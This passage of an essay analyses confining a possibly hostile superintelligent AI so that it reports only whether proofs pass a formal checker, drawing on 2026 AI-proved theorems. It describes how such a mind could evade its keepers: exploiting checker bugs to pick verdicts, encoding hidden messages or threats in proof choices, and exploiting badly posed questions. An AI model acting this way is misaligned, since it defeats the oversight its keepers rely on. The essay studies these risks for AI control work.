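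*pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* offers a partial fix that uses *interactive proofs*, in which the checker exchanges many messages with the mind and chooses some of its questions at random. In principle, this lets a weak checker confirm with near certainty the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The checker can also confirm that something does not exist, such as a shorter proof. The keepers can therefore demand the first proof in the ordering, along with evidence that it is the first, so the mind can supply only that exact text or nothing. It is unclear how much extra work this would require of the mind, and it might be too much even for a very advanced one.

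### What a pass could have been worth in November 2026

Two recent results give an idea of the channel's value. Neither came from a model confined in this way, but both have proofs in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the first. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about *n*³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81 operations. The exponent ω is the lowest power that any method can approach. By 2024 researchers had lowered the upper limit on ω to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 9/4.

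Keepers with only a pass-or-fail channel would probably not have thought to ask about 9/4, but they could still have found it by submitting theorems in pairs. The midpoint between 2 and 2.371 is 2.1855, so they would start with "ω is at most 2.1855" and "ω is at least 2.1855". A mind that knew the answer could prove only the second, and the keepers would then search the upper half of the range. Nine pairs would narrow the range to less than a thousandth, in which 9/4 is the obvious simple fraction, and a nineteenth theorem would confirm it. The mind could stop this search by withholding proofs, but it could not lead the keepers to a wrong number.

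Just knowing that the lower limit holds is valuable to researchers, because they can stop looking for methods that beat 9/4. For the upper limit, a pass would establish that faster methods exist without supplying one, and people wanted the method as well. Shpilka wrote one out in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), within weeks of OpenAI's earlier paper on the upper limit. Maier expects neither half of the result to change practical computing, because it concerns how the number of operations grows for ever larger matrices.

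The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture suits the channel better, because Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had stated it precisely long before. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a quantity between 0 and 1 depends on many on-off switches through a fairly simple formula, and varies noticeably, then at least one switch has a noticeable effect by itself. They had already proved that, if this were true, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random data could not get by with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer. When the proof from PSI passed Lean, that consequence became a theorem too.

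One bit can thus settle much more than a single theorem, because mathematicians have often spent years deriving results that depend on an unproved statement. One example is the Unique Games Conjecture, which was part of OpenAI's October release and also has a Lean certificate. As Aaronson explains, it implies that for a whole range of optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than a standard method does. A "pass" from the proof checker would have settled all of these questions at once, without any of the proof leaving the box.

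Experts do give weight to a proof's passing a formal check. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson says he has not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture but believes it. He cites the Lean certificate and the human experts who have gone over the argument, whereas the keepers of a confined mind would have only the certificate.

### Faults in the checker and in the question

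A certificate is only as reliable as the checker that issued it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes how Lean accepted a false result. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple sequence of numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof. A different bug let it pass a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report of the flaw.

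Such a bug is very damaging because anyone who can prove one contradiction can prove any statement. A mind that knew of one could pass or fail each theorem as it chose, and its keepers would be back to an ordinary yes-or-no oracle without realising it. People found the Collatz bug because Kumar published the whole file, but these keepers would have destroyed the proof and could not inspect it afterwards.

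Using several checkers makes this much harder. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels. Claude models, under close human supervision, wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults, so its developers also made a version in another programming language, which is very unlikely to share them. Keepers could require every checker to accept a proof before the device displays a pass. They would still depend on the hardware, where a single flipped bit could turn a fail into a pass.

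Even a perfect checker can be given the wrong question. Miranda (2026) advises in *Asking the Right Question*: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Maier gives a small example from the matrix result. The paper's theorem covers methods that use division, but the version proved in Lean does not. This makes little difference to the exponent.

Larger mismatches can arise when an AI translates a written argument into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a formal proof may not match the text it is supposed to verify, and that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. This is a serious problem for people who want to rely on the text, but less so for keepers who learn only that the proof passed, because they never see a text. But those keepers must write the formal statement themselves,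 and a superhuman mind would quickly notice if they accidentally wrote one that was easy to prove and didn't mean what they intended.

### Wanting to read the proof

People usually want more than a verdict of pass or fail. PSI announced its proof on 6 November, and the next day Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) published *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, an exposition for human readers. It gives up some of the original's numerical precision to bring out the main ideas, and relates each step to earlier work. Mathematicians value a proof partly for methods they can use elsewhere, and a verdict alone doesn't give them those methods.

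A proof may also contain discoveries that nobody asked for. In *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, Faisal (2026) reports that two outside mathematicians found one in the matrix paper. While proving its main result, OpenAI's model had also established a new lower limit on the size of circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. This settled a question open since the 1970s, and nobody at OpenAI had noticed. Keepers who destroyed the file would have lost this result too.

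Reading the proof, however, reopens the channel. Christiano warned that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, could contain an encoded threat. Such a proof now exists. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models produced 17.4 million lines of Lean code. If a hostile author had just one free choice per line, such as which of two equivalent steps to take, the file could hold 17.4 million hidden bits, or more than 1,000 pages of plain text. Nothing suggests that this file hides anything, but keepers who published such a file from a mind they distrusted could not rule out a hidden message to someone who knew how to read it.

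Keepers might compromise by passing the proof through a simple program that renames everything and puts the steps in a standard order. This would remove many of the mind's free choices, but not its choice of argument. The keepers could also keep the proof sealed and let human mathematicians look for their own proof, which should be easier once they know the theorem is true.

### Advice that no checker can judge

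The larger limit is that people can state few of their problems as theorems. A checker works from a formal description, and someone has to make sure that description matches the world.

| What the keepers want | What a checker could confirm | What people would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | the proof is valid | whether the formal statement says what they meant |
| Software for a pacemaker | the code meets its written specification | whether the specification covers everything a heart may do |
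| A cancer drug | the molecule meets a list of numerical limits | whether it helps patients and is safe for them |
| A plan to buy a company | the arithmetic is right | what the staff, customers and rivals will do |
| A tax reform | the arithmetic is right | how people will respond, and whether the result is fair |

Pacemaker software is close to what a checker can handle, but the keepers would need the code itself, and the mind could choose among the many programs that meet the same specification. For the last three rows, the checker covers only the easy part of the problem, so keepers would have to rely on clinical trials, experience or the narrow-answer designs of Armstrong and O'Rorke. Keepers can use trials to check a drug without trusting its inventor, but trials take years and expose patients to something that a hostile mind may have designed.

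Even in mathematics, choosing the theorem can be most of the work. In the Arbital dialogue, Bob speaks for researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He says such a machine would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades but his own by only a week or a month, because his colleagues spend most of their time thinking up theorems, not proving them. When Alice suggests letting the machine propose theorems, Bob replies that this would give it a rich output channel and many ways to influence the design of future AI.

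Others are more hopeful. *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* lists building software and hardware to a specification, finding software flaws and breaking codes as things a proof-checking design could clearly do. It treats molecular machinery as uncertain because people may be unable to specify it mathematically. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives a longer list, though its author expected only two or three of the uses to be practical with systems built before the singularity. A commenter found only one use on the list plausible, and even that one would need a formal definition of "helpful, harmless, and honest".

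Proof-only output therefore answers the conceptual objection. A mind limited to one bit per theorem could be very valuable to mathematicians, and indirectly to everyone who uses their results. Proof-only output is a much weaker answer to Vinge's argument about competition, because customers mostly pay for code, designs and advice that they can read and use immediately. A company could keep its strongest mind for theorems and sell weaker models for everything else, but it would have to turn down all the other work that mind could do. It would lose more by doing so as rivals put comparable minds to general use.
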